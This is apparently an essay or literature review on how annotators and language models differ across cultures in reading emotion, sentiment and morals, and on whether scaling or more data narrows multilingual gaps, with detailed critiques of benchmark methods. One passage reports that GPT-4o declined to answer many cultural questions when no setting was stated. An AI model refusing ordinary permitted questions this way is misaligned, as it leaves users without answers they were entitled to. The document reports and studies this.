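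Annotators often disagree. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports at least some disagreement on 46% of the texts in a dataset of abusive messages, 66% in EPIC, 69% in a hate speech dataset and 73% in a dataset about people's stances on issues. But these percentages are little help in judging whether the disagreement is meaningful. If every text had an obvious answer and each of five annotators picked the wrong label by accident 10% of the time, 41% of texts would still have at least one dissenter. The percentage also rises with the number of annotators, so it is not comparable between datasets.

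Some labels in EPIC may be careless. Frenda and colleagues included check questions that told annotators whether to answer yes or no, and kept annotators who got at least half of them right. Each person labelled 200 texts and saw about two checks, so someone clicking at random would have a 75% chance of passing. The researchers acknowledge that some random noise may remain, but they chose to trust their annotators because stricter filtering could remove unusual but sincere opinions.

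Lee and colleagues took 400 posts whose labels differed between countries and sorted the likely reasons into four categories from an existing scheme: careless labelling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Ambiguity accounted for 44.3% and subjectivity for 37.5%, and the other two together made up about 18%. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. The results support Plank's view that much disagreement is not error. But two of the researchers had to guess why strangers had disagreed, and a careless answer to an ambiguous post looks the same as a thoughtful one. Their initial agreement on the reasons was only moderate (a kappa of 0.56).

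One compromise is to keep the whole distribution of answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a contest on learning from disagreement that includes the MultiPICo data with both hard and soft labels. If three of five people call a reply ironic, the hard label is "ironic" and the soft label is 60% ironic, 40% not. A system that always predicts the majority answer with certainty would do well on the hard labels but badly on the soft ones.

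Soft labels preserve mistakes as well as minority opinions, and they are imprecise when there are few annotators. The number of labels per exchange in MultiPICo ranges from 2 to 21. If a community is evenly split over a reply, a panel of five will still divide 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 about 38% of the time, making the reply look much clearer than it is. A soft label also does not show who disagreed. A 60–40 split could mean that two communities read a text differently or that individuals within each community do. Telling these apart requires several annotators from each community, as in Lee and colleagues' dataset.

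### A baseline from one native speaker

When native speakers disagree, one person's score depends on both how carefully they read and how closely their views match those of the people who made the gold labels. Suppose a test has 40 texts, of which 32 are clear and 8 divide communities A and B as in the example above. A careful reader from either community matches the gold label on 95% of the clear texts. On the other eight, a reader from A matches 90% and a reader from B matches 30%. Their expected scores are then 94% for A and 82% for B. This 12-point difference has nothing to do with ability, and it is larger than the 10-point human lead in the five-language comparison's Norwegian sentiment test, which had one annotator.

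*BESSTIE* gives a rough idea of how often two native speakers agree on sentiment. For each variety of English, Srirag and colleagues asked a second person to label 50 of the texts. The kappas for sentiment were 0.61 in Australian English, 0.65 in Indian English and 0.79 in British English. About half of the texts in each variety are positive, so these kappas mean that the two people chose the same label for roughly 80% to 90% of the texts. If the first person's labels are the gold labels, a second native speaker can therefore be marked wrong on roughly 10% to 20% of the texts without misreading any of them. For sarcasm, the kappas were only 0.47 to 0.63.

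On the Arabic sentiment test, El Assadi and colleagues' annotator matched 95% of the labels. Mohammad and colleagues found that, on average, only 73.8% of Arabic speakers chose the most popular label for a post, although their annotators could also answer "neutral", which makes agreement harder. The 40 texts in the Arabic test may have been unusually clear, or the annotator may have agreed unusually closely with the original labellers. It is impossible to tell with only one annotator. Another Arabic speaker might have scored well below 95%, which would have reduced the lead over the best embedding model by the same amount.

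A better baseline would include several readers from each community and report the range of their scores. It would score each reader against labels from their own community and against the overall majority, leaving that reader's own answers out of both. For a test of 40 texts, five readers from each of five countries would supply only 1,000 labels in total.

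## Whether models reproduce cultural differences in emotion and moral reading

If communities read a text differently, a fair test needs a separate answer key for each community. A model scores well only if its answers vary between communities as people's answers do. Researchers have built several such tests for emotion and one for the lessons people draw from stories. The models' answers usually changed too little or in the wrong direction, but the answer keys also have problems.

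### Pride and shame in Japan and the United States

Americans tend to express pride openly, while people in Japan more often hold it back and are more accepting of shame. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, tested whether language models had learned this difference. They gave GPT-3 six situations involving praise or an award and measured the probability it assigned to sentences such as "I feel proud" and "I feel embarrassed". They expected pride to be more likely in English and shame in Japanese, but found no consistent pattern.

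Comparing a sentence's probability with its translation's reveals little, because longer or rarer wording lowers the probability regardless of culture. Comparing two emotions within each language avoids part of this problem. In the published figures, GPT-3 gave "proud" a higher probability than "embarrassed" by a wider margin in Japanese than in English in all six situations, the opposite of what the team expected. With "ashamed" instead of "embarrassed", the margin was wider in Japanese in three situations and in English in the other three.

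The team then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions such as how they would feel if guests kept their shoes on indoors. Each question had an English version that began "You live in Japan" (or another country) and a version in the local language that named no country. Two volunteers per language rated how closely each answer matched what they would expect from a native speaker. For Chinese and Japanese, they rated the answers as more appropriate when the question was in English and named the country.

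In one example, Havaldar and colleagues asked GPT-4 how a person would feel confronting a friend in the friend's home. In English, GPT-4 said that someone living in Japan would feel nervous but determined to resolve the problem. In Japanese, it described a fun and exciting experience. The researchers treat this as a cultural failure, but the Japanese question used *taiketsu*, a word that can also refer to a contest, so the model may have been describing a game.

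One study measured how far apart 271 emotions were from each other in embedding models, and checked whether the distances followed the same pattern as in English. In models trained separately on each language, the average correlation with English was 0.06 for Japanese and 0.22 for Spanish. The multilingual XLM-RoBERTa arranged the emotions much more like English, with average correlations of 0.49 and 0.63. It is less clear that this erases real cultural differences, because separately trained models also differ for other reasons, such as the kind of text they learned from.

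### The same 400 questions in six countries

For *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 questions about how people would feel in everyday situations, such as not tipping a waiter or seeing a guest leave food on the plate. They translated the questions into five other languages with Google Translate, and native speakers checked the translations. At least five people in each of six countries then chose from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral, and the majority answer became that country's gold label.

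The table shows the best accuracy among 11 models when the prompt named the country. The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were all released in 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

| Country | Best with an English prompt | Best with a local-language prompt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 65% | – |
| Mexico (Spanish) | 64% | 65% |
| Germany (German) | 68% | 72% |
| United Arab Emirates (Arabic) | 61% | 56% |
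| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 54% | 51% |
| India (Hindi) | 41% | 41% |

87% of the German gold labels are "neutral", so a program that always answered "neutral" would beat all 11 models there, even though the models' highest score is on the German data. In the Emirates, where 58% of the labels are neutral, the same program would come within 3 points of the best model.

The German labels may also reflect the particular annotators more than Germany. Their majority answer was "neutral" for being accepted as a medical student, which was labeled as joy in the other five countries, and also for having one's parents arrange a marriage without asking. Some annotators may have chosen "neutral" by default. Belay and colleagues do not report how well annotators in the same country agreed, which would have helped to settle this. Agreement between countries ranged from 29% for Germany and India to 55% for Germany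 and the Emirates. Even 55% is not much better than chance, which alone would make both countries' labels "neutral" on about 50% of the questions.

Belay and colleagues also tested prompts that did not name a country. They conclude that naming it is crucial, particularly for languages with fewer resources. Averages worked out from their tables, for the five countries other than the United States, give weaker support:

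| Prompt | Four commercial models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| English, country named | 50.3% | 46.6% |
| English, no country | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Local language, country named | 47.7% | 36.8% |
| Local language, no country | 46.4% | 35.9% |

Naming the country in English raised the commercial models' average by about 3 points and lowered the open models' average by about the same amount, though one small model accounted for most of the drop. The language of the prompt mattered much more for the open models, which scored 10 to 14 points higher in English. The paper reports that naming the country raised GPT-4's score in Hindi by 21 points, but its tables show a fall from 41% to 40%.

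GPT-4's answers seem to have changed little from country to country. The paper prints its answers to seven questions for all six countries, and GPT-4 gave the same answer everywhere to six of them. For example, it predicted guilt about not tipping even in Germany and the Emirates, where the gold label is neutral. The exception was a question about a colleague who joins a meeting ten minutes late. GPT-4 predicted anger in every country except the United States, where the gold label was anger.

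Belay and colleagues also suggest that models do worse on India and Ethiopia because their training data represents those cultures less well. Part of their evidence is that models given English prompts that didn't name a country scored lower against the Indian and Ethiopian labels. But the questions in those prompts were the same for every country, so the team was presumably comparing one set of answers with six sets of labels. GPT-4 scored 63% against the Mexican labels, 58% against the American labels and 37% against the Indian labels. Since Indian labels differ most from those of other countries, any single set of answers that matches the other countries' labels well will tend to score badly against India's.

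### Scenarios chosen by models

Dai and colleagues built a larger test, CEDAR, from scenarios they expected to arouse different emotions in different cultures. Playing games secretly at work, for example, has the gold label embarrassment in Japanese and amusement in the other six languages. Two extra native speakers checked each language's labels. The table shows their agreement with the labels on 100 written scenarios (an average F1 score, multiplied by 100) and the accuracy of three models on all 1,166. One of these three had the highest score of the 17 models in every language.

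| Language | New annotators | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0 | 61.8 | 57.5 | 53.7 |
| Spanish | 80.8 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Swahili | 80.6 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 50.4 |
| Japanese | 74.9 | 29.6 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Chinese | 70.5 | 47.5 | 43.1 | 40.3 |
| Arabic | 67.3 | 49.7 | 51.5 | 46.6 |
| Hindi | 65.0 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 47.5 |

The comparison between people and models is rough because F1 and accuracy are different measures, but people seem to be well ahead in every language. Their lead over the best model is about 19 points in English, compared with 16 in Arabic and 14 in Hindi. A lack of knowledge about non-Western cultures cannot explain the English gap. One likely cause is having to choose among 14 emotions, some of them similar, such as contentment and happiness.

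Japanese has the largest gap, about 32 points. Embarrassment is the gold label for 326 of the Japanese scenarios, compared with an average of 207 across languages, and all 17 models chose it less often than people did. A model that always answered "embarrassment" would score 28% in Japanese, almost as high as Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This looks like a real failure to predict how Japanese readers respond, although the way the models used the Japanese labels may explain part of it.

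All these scores are hard to interpret because of how the scenarios were selected. GPT-4.5 wrote about 42,000 short narratives from existing collections of customs and social situations. After some basic filtering, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5 labelled each scenario in every language. The team kept those where most of the three models agreed within each language but their answers varied between languages. They then picked the scenario with the greatest variation from each group of similar ones. People labelled only the remaining scenarios.

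Keeping only the scenarios that a model labels differently in two languages selects for the model's mistakes as well as for cultural differences. Suppose that English and Swahili speakers agree about 800 of 1,000 scenarios and differ about 200. A model gives the right answer 90% of the time in English and 70% in Swahili, and a wrong answer in one language never matches its answer in the other. The filter removes the 504 scenarios that people agree about and the model gets right in both languages. People agree about 296 of the 496 that remain. The model's accuracy on those 496 is about 80% in English and 40% in Swahili, so the filter has doubled the gap from 20 points to 40.

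Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped filter the scenarios and then took the test, so this problem affects them directly. It probably also affects other models that make similar mistakes. The filter also removed scenarios that people in different cultures read differently but that the models gave the same label for every culture, which would have been the clearest examples of a model ignoring culture. CEDAR's scores therefore do not measure how well models handle cultural differences in everyday texts. Having people label a random sample of the rejected scenarios would help measure the effect.

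Dai and colleagues did not name a country in their prompts, so the language was the only clue to whose emotions the model should predict. Arabic, English and Spanish are poor clues because people speak them in many countries. Matching the language of the instructions to that of the scenario did not reliably help. On Japanese scenarios with images, Gemma3-27B scored 30% with Japanese instructions, 39% with Arabic ones and 44% with English ones. The scenarios were the same each time, so the score with Japanese instructions evidently understates how well the model can interpret them.

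### Expressing emotions and reporting them

Two newer studies compare models with people's reports of their own emotions rather than with annotators' guesses. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that bring people together, such as friendly feelings, than to those that set a person apart, such as pride, while European Americans did the reverse.

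The team gave the same survey to six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and told them to answer as a member of each group. All six favoured the emotions that bring people together, whichever group they were answering as. This was right for Latin Americans but wrong for European Americans. A shortage of text about European Americans is not a plausible explanation for the error, because they wrote a great deal of the English-language training data. Training models to be agreeable may make them favour friendliness for everyone, but the team did not test this.

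The language of the prompt again affected the results. Translating the Latin American prompts from the original Spanish into English improved the overall match with the survey for all six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 2 to 6 out of a possible 8, with one point added for each human pattern it reproduced and one subtracted for each it reversed.

Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, used 5,250 events described by students in 15 countries for an international survey, along with the emotion the student felt in each. All the descriptions are in English, many of them translated. Six models had to choose among seven emotions while adopting a persona (an assigned identity) from each of the 15 countries.

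Changing the persona's country had little effect on accuracy, which was between 0.70 and 0.76 for most models. Matching the persona to the writer's country helped only sometimes. GPT-4o reached 0.67 on Chinese events when answering as a Chinese person, but Mistral did slightly better on them as a Brazilian (0.48) than as a Chinese person (0.45).

The writer's country mattered more than the persona. Events from China and Zambia were the hardest to label with every persona. Chinese and Zambian students may express emotions in ways that the models don't recognise, but their descriptions may also be shorter or less well translated. Turdubaeva and Lee did not ask people to label the events, so there is no human baseline.

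### The morals of stories

Stories leave more room for interpretation than a choice among emotions does. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people living in a country where that language is spoken each wrote a one-sentence moral, giving 588 in all. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote one moral per story and language after being told to imagine growing up in the corresponding country.

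Wu and Piper used three embedding models to measure how similar two morals for the same story were. Morals written in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and morals written in the same language were 0.011 more similar (p = 0.054). Wu and Piper call this a small but potentially meaningful cultural difference. Similarity had a standard deviation of about 0.15 across pairs, so a random pair in the same language would be more similar than a random pair in different languages only about 52% of the time.

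Even this small difference may not be cultural. People in the same language group read the same translation and may have reused its words. Two of the three embedding models also compared the morals in their original languages, and such models can place sentences closer together just because they share a language. The p-value is also uncertain. An appendix table gives nearly the same difference with p = 0.005, and both calculations treat pairs as more independent than they are, because each moral appears in 41 pairs.

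By this measure, nearly all the variation is between individuals and very little is between language groups. This does not rule out an effect of culture on how people read stories. Three readers per translation are too few to detect subtle differences, and a similarity score could miss a difference in values between two sentences that use similar words.

The morals that models wrote were much more alike across languages than people's were, with an average similarity of 0.57 for Gemini and 0.68 for GPT-4o. Wu and Piper write that two small models varied more than people, but their table shows all seven varying less. For a story from the Netherlands, "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals. Wu and Piper see this uniformity as a sign that models flatten cultural differences.

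However, the comparison is between one model answering 14 times and many people answering once each. One person writing morals in 14 languages would probably repeat a favourite idea too. To separate the effect of culture from individual variety, the team would need to collect several morals from each model in each language and then compare similarity within and between languages, as they did for people. With only one moral per language, the results show that a model is less varied than a group of people, but they don't show that it is less sensitive to culture.

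Readers did not seem to mind the lack of variety in the models' morals. In a survey with 2,100 judgements, people preferred the morals GPT-4o wrote to those written by humans, even humans from their own country and language. When choosing between human morals, they slightly preferred those from their own group. The morals GPT-4o and Gemini wrote were also more similar to human morals than human morals were to one another, probably because the models expressed ideas that many readers share. A model can therefore score well on average while failing to represent less common readings.

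### Adding cultural context

If models lack cultural knowledge, supplying it should improve their scores. Pujari and Goldwasser (2024), in *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, tested this on Chinese conversations. A language model such as GPT-3.5 first described the social norms that each conversation followed or broke. People familiar with Chinese culture then grouped the descriptions into 35 broader norms, such as respect for authority. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to label the conversations with and without this context. The table gives Llama's F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.

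| Conversations and task | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| TV scripts, emotion | 45.5 | 48.4 |
| TV transcripts, emotion | 24.7 | 29.8 |
| TV transcripts, sentiment | 53.9 | 55.0 |
| Online chats and forums, emotion | 60.1 | 62.2 |

The context helped in every case, by 1 to 5 points. But besides cultural norms, it included ordinary facts, such as the setting and how the speakers were related. Knowing that two people are mother and son could help a model interpret a remark in any culture. Pujari and Goldwasser did not test the facts without the norms, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the norms.

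The norms are also evidence on whether text can supply cultural knowledge, because a model trained on text wrote the descriptions. Human judges found 81% of these descriptions relevant to the conversation before any filtering. Much of the useful knowledge was evidently already in the model, although people had to organise it and other models had to check it.

Later attempts have used additional training. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), which studies whether models recognise culture-specific stereotypes, tested training on instructions in the local language. Qwen's score in Dutch rose from 0.208 to 0.310, and Llama's in Chinese rose from 0.359 to 0.404. However, Mistral did slightly worse in Chinese, and Llama's Dutch score fell in two of the tests. The improvement was most consistent in the American setting, so some of it may come from extra training in general rather than from anything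 specific to the local language or culture. Recognising a stereotype is also a different task from predicting an emotion.

### The risk of stereotypes

A model given only a reader's country may stereotype the people who live there. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) tested four models with personas of 110 nationalities and found that the models' emotion labels overgeneralised cultural norms. In one example, a model answered "anger" for an event when given an American persona and "sadness" for the same event when given a Zambian one. Turdubaeva and Lee likewise found that models gave shame as an answer more often for Chinese personas.

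Stories written by models show a related problem. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) found that models mostly inserted cultural details into a fixed template and left the plot and values unchanged. The details included offensive stereotypes for some regions, though not for most countries.

Models can also fail to answer when a prompt leaves out the country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared English prompts that stated the cultural setting with local-language prompts that did not. Without a stated setting, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of questions about cities and 32% of questions about names. Stating the setting can therefore bring out knowledge that the language alone does not. The paper also examines stereotyping and more uniform answers as possible drawbacks.

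A model that answers "shame" more often when given a Chinese persona may be reflecting a real cultural difference rather than a stereotype. If Chinese people do feel shame more often in a given situation, the increase should bring the model's answers closer to theirs. But accuracy against a single gold label can't fully distinguish knowledge from stereotype, because a model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score.

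A better test compares the full range of answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did this by asking each model each survey question 190 times. The models' ratings varied much less than people's, and making the models' output more random did little to increase the variation.

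## What larger models and more training data do to the gap

El Assadi and colleagues told developers that more training data alone would not close the gaps they had found between people and models. Whether they are right depends on what a developer adds:

- text in every language the model learns
- text in one language, such as Arabic
- parameters, which make the model larger
- labelled examples of the task, such as sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity

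Any of these could work where the others fail. For similarity, the evidence so far is clearest for labelled examples, which removed most of the deficit in Sinhala and Tamil in tests by Ranasinghe and colleagues.

### The arithmetic of a shrinking gap

Researchers summarise the effect of extra text with a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as a model gets more text, parameters or computation. A simple version is

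error = floor + a / Dᵇ

where D is the amount of text, and a and b are numbers estimated from models already trained. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited text, and the rest is the excess error. Suppose that the excess is 0.02 in English and 0.08 in another language, and that b is 0.3 in both. Ten times as much text then divides each excess by 10^0.3, or about 2. The table compares this case with three variations on it.

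| Case | Gap before | Gap after | Ratio of excess errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the text in both languages | 0.06 | 0.03 | stays at 4 |
| The same, but b is only 0.25 in the other language | 0.06 | 0.035 | rises from 4 to 4.5 |
| The same, but the other language's floor is 0.05 higher | 0.11 | 0.08 | stays at 4 |
| Ten times the text in the other language only | 0.06 | 0.02 | falls from 4 to 2 |

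A researcher who reports differences and one who reports ratios can therefore disagree about whether the same gap is closing. Only a higher floor makes part of the gap permanent, as in the third case, where the gap never falls below 0.05 however much text the developer adds. One measurement can't show whether part of a gap is permanent, because a model can get the same score today on a language with a high floor and on a language with too little text.

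Larger models and more training data can narrow the gap with people only by lowering the model's error rate. If a reader makes errors on 5% of items and a model on 10%, and the model's floor (the error that would remain however much text it was trained on) is 2%, the model would need about 26 times as much text to match the reader. If its floor were 7%, it would never match the reader. Whether more data can close the gap therefore depends on whether the model's floor is below the reader's error rate.

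Labelled examples might still narrow the gap after more ordinary text has stopped doing so. For example, a few thousand ratings from one country could teach a model that raters there use only the middle of a scale, which it may never learn from extra news articles.

### Varieties of English

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured how gaps between varieties of English change with scale. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model. This is far less computation than developers use for leading models. They then measured each model's loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on writing from the United States and ten other places. They expressed each gap as a ratio:

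loss in the variety / loss in US English = γCᐞ, with the exponent ᐞ = β(US) − β(variety)

Here C is the amount of computation, γ sets the starting ratio, and each β is the rate at which loss falls. If loss falls faster for a variety than for US English, the exponent is negative and the ratio shrinks.

Predictions improved for all the varieties of English, but at different rates. With each tenfold increase in computation, the gap with US English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5% for Canada and hardly changed for Singapore. It widened by 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigeria and by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lanka. The starting gaps were a poor guide to these trends. On one of the three collections, small models predicted Sri Lankan English better than Canadian English, but larger models predicted Canadian English better.

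The ratio of the Nigerian loss to the US loss can grow while the difference between them shrinks. If the US loss falls from 1.2 to 0.9 while the Nigerian loss goes from 5% to 6% above it, the difference falls from 0.060 to 0.054. The formula also leaves out the floor, so it cannot distinguish slow improvement in Nigerian English from a higher floor.

The gap tended to narrow faster for places with more English-speaking internet users when the test texts were collected (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84). This suggests that the amount of local text in the training data matters, although Held and colleagues did not vary that amount directly.

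The experiment varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Making models larger while keeping the amount of text fixed changed the relative gaps in much the same way as adding computation had, helping Canadians more than Nigerians. Giving a model more text while keeping its size fixed helped everyone about equally, leaving the relative gaps almost unchanged. But that model had only 40 million parameters, and a larger one might make better use of the extra text. The extra text also had the same mixture as before, so the experiment didn't test the effect of adding Nigerian text in particular.

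Some gaps in the same study nearly closed. On a test of academic knowledge, the smallest models trained on one collection had a loss 29% worse in the humanities than in science and mathematics. With the largest computing budget, the difference was within 5%.

### Languages that share a model

Most languages have much less text than any variety of English. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and measured loss in 48 languages. The table shows the floors and exponents they estimated for models each trained on a single language. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can use.

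| Language | Different tokens available | Floor and exponent, own vocabulary | Floor and exponent, shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.67, 0.41 | 0.83, 0.63 |
| Russian | 705 billion | 0.82, 0.63 | 0.76, 0.49 |
| French | 363 billion | 0.76, 0.64 | 0.66, 0.45 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 1.08, 0.46 | 1.18, 0.49 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.52, 0.39 | 0.63, 0.43 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.00, 0.26 | 0.00, 0.30 |

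Swahili and Hindi have the lowest floors, whereas one might expect low-resource languages to have the highest if their performance had a limit that more text could not raise. I would not read much into this, because a floor of zero would mean that a large enough model could predict every Swahili text perfectly. The English floor also rises from 0.67 to 0.83 when only the vocabulary changes. These estimates are too unstable to establish or rule out a permanent gap between languages.

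Longpre and colleagues' estimated exponents differ more between languages than the researchers suggest when they describe the curves as nearly parallel, with similar returns to extra text and parameters. With separate vocabularies, ten times as much text would reduce the part of the loss that depends on the amount of text by 77% in French, 61% in English and 45% in Swahili.

Ten times as much Swahili text would also be hard to find. It would bring the collection to about the size of the Hindi one, which is still less than 0.3% of the English one. Developers often make a small collection go further by training on it repeatedly, but repetition has diminishing returns. If U is the number of different tokens and a model reads D tokens in total, the team estimates their value as

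U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

once D exceeds U. The number λ sets how quickly repeated text loses value. If λ were 0.5, reading a collection ten times would be worth about as much as having three times as much new text, and no amount of further repetition would be worth more. In the experiments, progress in Hindi and Swahili slowed as repetition increased.

Text in other languages can partly make up for the shortage, but the languages also compete for a model's capacity. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues model it as

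loss = floor + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text in the language tested. They estimate φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. Doubling the number of languages therefore raises the term for model size by about 8% and lowers the term for text by about 3%. The languages crowd one another, but each needs slightly less text of its own.

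By this estimate, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without worse performance in any of them needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less text per language. Adding parameters reduces the harm from adding languages more than adding text does. However, the team gave every language in a mixture an equal share of the training text, and the shares in real collections are far from equal.

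How well a model learns a language also depends on which other languages it learns with it. Languages that share a script interfered with each other less when paired, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto appeared to do badly with every partner, but those scores were predicted from other experiments, not measured directly. Interference was weaker in larger models.

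For a language with as little training text as Swahili, sharing a model with other languages is almost certainly worthwhile. The team compared training a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on one language with continuing to train a multilingual model on that language. Starting from the multilingual model gave better results until training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A Swahili model would have to train on the whole Swahili collection nearly 190 times to reach the lower figure.

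These studies measure text prediction, not similarity or sentiment. Held and colleagues caution that researchers know little about how differences in loss between varieties of English affect people who use the models. A model might predict the next word slightly worse in a Nigerian tweet than in an American one and still classify both tweets correctly.

### Values and cultural knowledge

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also reflect its speakers' values more closely. They asked each model, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine asking a group of random people a question and write their answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each answer as for or against. The researchers measured cultural alignment as the Spearman correlation between the shares in favour in the models' answers and the shares in favour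 in the World Values Survey and a related European survey. These surveys ask people in 92 countries about subjects such as work, family and religion.

They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, with three successive OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Among the Gemma models, better scores on language tests went with closer alignment in all four languages. The OpenAI models were inconsistent:

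| Language | Coefficient for language ability | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Portuguese | 0.089 | 0.10 |
| Danish | 0.009 | 0.89 |
| Dutch | −0.19 | 0.004 |

The English and Portuguese coefficients are similar, although only the English one is statistically significant, so the real exceptions are Danish and Dutch. Each coefficient is based on only three models. GPT-3.5 Turbo also translated the questions and labelled all the answers, and any mistakes it made in Danish or Dutch would have affected every model's score.

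Much of the variation came from unstable answers. When Rystrøm and colleagues repeated a question, the models' answers varied more than results did across repeated samples from the human survey. How consistently a model answered predicted its alignment better than its language ability did, with a coefficient of 0.62. The highest alignment score was only about 0.4. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and agreeing with a population about religion or work is a different skill from recognising whether a review is positive. The study is a good reason not to assume that language ability brings cultural alignment, but it does not show that sentiment or similarity scores will stop improving.

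Larger models seem to improve more reliably on questions about cultural facts and customs. For *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to help turn web pages about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures into about 44,100 questions. The table shows the share that three sizes of Qwen2.5 answered correctly.

| Questions | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
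| Spanish-speaking cultures, in English | 0.832 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Spanish-speaking cultures, in Spanish | 0.659 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Chinese culture, in English | 0.741 | 0.783 | 0.798 |
| Chinese culture, in Chinese | 0.827 | 0.871 | 0.586 |

Larger models mostly did better, and the gain was greatest on the questions in Spanish, where the smallest model was weakest. The largest model's scores collapsed in Chinese, about equally across all five categories of question. That looks more like a technical fault, such as answers in the wrong format, than a loss of knowledge about China.

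Zhang and colleagues also conclude that adding multilingual data does not necessarily improve cultural understanding. Their evidence comes from two PolyLM models, which had additional multilingual training. The smaller one got 11% of the English questions about each culture right, and the larger one got 46% right on Spanish-speaking cultures and 23% on Chinese culture. Many of the questions were multiple-choice or true/false, and the smaller model probably did worse than chance on those. Models this weak may have failed to follow the instructions, and they are a poor test of whether more text in a language helps.

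Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) also used the World Values Survey in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, with a more controlled method. Held and colleagues had trained 85 models of the same design on one of their collections, and the new study tested how well these models predicted the answers of people of a given country, age, sex and background. Predictions improved steadily with computation, which explained 85% of the variation in loss. Nobody had trained the models on survey answers, so they must have learned something about people's opinions from web text.

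The team then tested 35 other open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They checked how well a model's general ability, measured by tests of subjects such as mathematics and common sense, predicted its accuracy on each country's survey. General ability explained 60% of the variation in accuracy between models for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

To look for a reason, Ziems and colleagues counted how often each place's ten largest urban areas appeared in a sample of the training text. General ability predicted accuracy better for places that the text mentioned more often (a Spearman correlation of 0.8). This correlation concerns how well general tests predict accuracy, so it doesn't show that models are more accurate about places that appear more often in their training text.

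Ziems and colleagues expect models to improve more slowly for underrepresented populations, but their own result for Myanmar is more hopeful. In the controlled models, predictions for Myanmar improved with computation, following a fairly clear trend. The best of the 35 open models had an error of 0.48 for Myanmar, compared with 0.23 for India, and the team estimates that 83 times as much computation could bring the Myanmar error close to zero. But that assumes the error falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase, which can't continue indefinitely because this kind of error cannot be negative. If 0.25 is instead the exponent in the type of scaling law the paper uses elsewhere, 83 times the computation would leave an error of about 0.16. That would still be a large improvement without adding any text chosen for its relevance to Myanmar.

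### Progress between generations

A new generation of models usually differs from the last in training text, training method and often size, so it is hard to tell why a gap has shrunk between generations. Results from new models can still refute a prediction that the gap will stay. GPT-5 matched the human readers on sentiment in Arabic, Norwegian and Russian, which is already some evidence against such a prediction.

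In the CultureScope results, the gap was smaller in the newer of two models of nearly the same size. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 83.2% of the English questions about Spanish-speaking cultures and 65.9% of those in Spanish, a gap of 17.3 points. The gap narrowed to 10.0 points in its successor, Qwen3-8B, almost entirely because the newer model did better in Spanish. With Qwen3-8B's step-by-step reasoning turned off, the gap was 11.4 points, so most of the improvement came from other changes. The Spanish and English questions came from different web pages, but both models answered the same questions, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain why the gap shrank.

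*Ticket-Bench* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2025) tested models on buying football tickets for a user who writes in one of six European languages. The teams, cities and names matched the language. A model attempted each task three times, and its score for the task was the cube of its success rate. Succeeding twice out of three earned only 0.30, so even occasional failures in one language sharply lowered a model's score in that language.

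| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 (Italian) | 0.75 (French) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 (Portuguese) | 0.93 (Spanish) | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 (Italian) | 0.85 (English) | 0.37 |

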